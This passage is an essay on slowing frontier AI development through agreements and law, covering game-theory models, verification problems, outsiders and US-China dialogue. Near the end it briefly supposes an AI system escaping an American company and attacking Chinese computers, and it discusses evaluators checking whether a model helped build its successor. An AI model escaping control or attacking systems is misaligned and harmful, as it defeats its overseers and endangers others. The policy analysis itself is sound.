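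In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm watches its rival and slows down for as long as the other does, without a signed agreement. American law generally allows a company to match a competitor on its own initiative. But firms that are already racing will find it hard to start slowing down, because each needs a reason to expect the other to do the same. Talking could give them that reason. In Kagel's repeated games, free communication before play led nearly everyone to start by cooperating. However, the companies' lawyers would stop their chief executives from discussing release dates with each other.

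Developers wouldn't need a private agreement if a law set the same speed limit for all of them. Amodei calls such a law the most effective method because it covers companies that refuse to cooperate. It would also leave the decision to people who don't profit from slower competition, although the companies could still lobby them.

### Cheats and outsiders

A limit on the speed of AI development works only if people can measure that speed. Amodei suggests the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for a limit on recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* replies that those talks capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Similarly, the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests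 left out underground explosions because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance.

Evaluators inside a company can see much more than a satellite can. They could check whether a new model had helped to build the next one during a 90-day wait, if they could read the records of the new model's work. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attributes the limits on evaluators' access partly to trade secrets, which even well-meaning companies have to protect. He also doubts that rules on risk reports could stop an unwilling developer from writing a report that satisfies the law but reveals little.

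An agreement also prevents less harm if some developers never join. In the example of the unilateralist's curse, suppose that four of the five developers publish only if at least three of them agree, while the fifth decides alone. The chance of the harmful publication falls from 58 to 17 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if all five took part. The partial agreement achieves most of the benefit because the fifth developer in the example is no more reckless than the rest, whereas in reality the least worried developer is the most likely to stay out.

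The outsider may also be too far behind to affect the risk yet. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the most capable firm, so a follower that races doesn't add to the hazard until it catches up. If an outsider is a year behind and continues at full speed while the leaders slow to half speed, it catches up in two years. A coalition of leaders therefore has limited time to persuade the outsider to join. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI are far enough ahead to slow down without the West losing its lead, but both companies would have to agree with him about the size of that lead.

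### Coalitions that face each other

American developers can cooperate with each other while competing against China. Their cooperation may even depend on that competition, since people in experiments at first contributed more to their own team when it faced a rival team. According to the Manhattan Institute, the developers want legal protection partly so that they can cooperate against Chinese companies that steal their models or train cheaper ones on their output. Such an agreement unites the American companies without slowing anyone's AI development.

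Amodei wants American companies to hold back, but he also wants to keep advanced chips from China and prevent the theft and copying of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The larger the American lead, the more time the leaders can spend on safety. In the example above, if export controls cut the follower's speed from 1 to 0.75, the follower would need four years to catch up instead of two.

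The New Indian Express argues that asking for both restraint and a wider lead is contradictory. It describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with four possible outcomes. Both sides may pause, both may race, or both may prefer to pause but fear that the other won't. In the fourth outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it. Subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, rather than when it has fewer chips. On this view, China would respond better to evidence about dangerous incidents than to export controls.

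These arguments are compatible up to a point. Export controls can delay China from catching up, but they don't affect whether it will want to pace once it has. They could also make an agreement less likely by persuading China that the real purpose is to keep it behind. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance.

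How much the prize matters depends on the kind of race. The New Indian Express argues that beliefs like Trump's, that "whoever wins AI, wins", leave the least room for an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests otherwise, if a stronger rivalry means that each side loses more from the other's progress. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.45 in the example lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes possible from 0.1 to 0.025, because two sides whose gains mostly cancel out lose little by slowing down together. But neither side ever wins in that model, and profits continue until a disaster. If the first side to reach some level of capability could permanently shut the other out, it could cheat without fearing a later response.

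The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about shared risks. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

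On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described his expectations for the next meeting, planned for Shenzhen the following week. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says that the two sides should exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, and that they should have no illusions about their differences. Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails when he met Xi in September because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

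If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt warning through an incident channel could stop China from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. The channel would not show either side how fast the other was developing AI, so it would do little to support a speed limit. Sharing test methods and details of incidents could do more if it led both governments to similar estimates of the danger. They could reach those estimates without trusting each other's promises, because each could run the tests on its own models.
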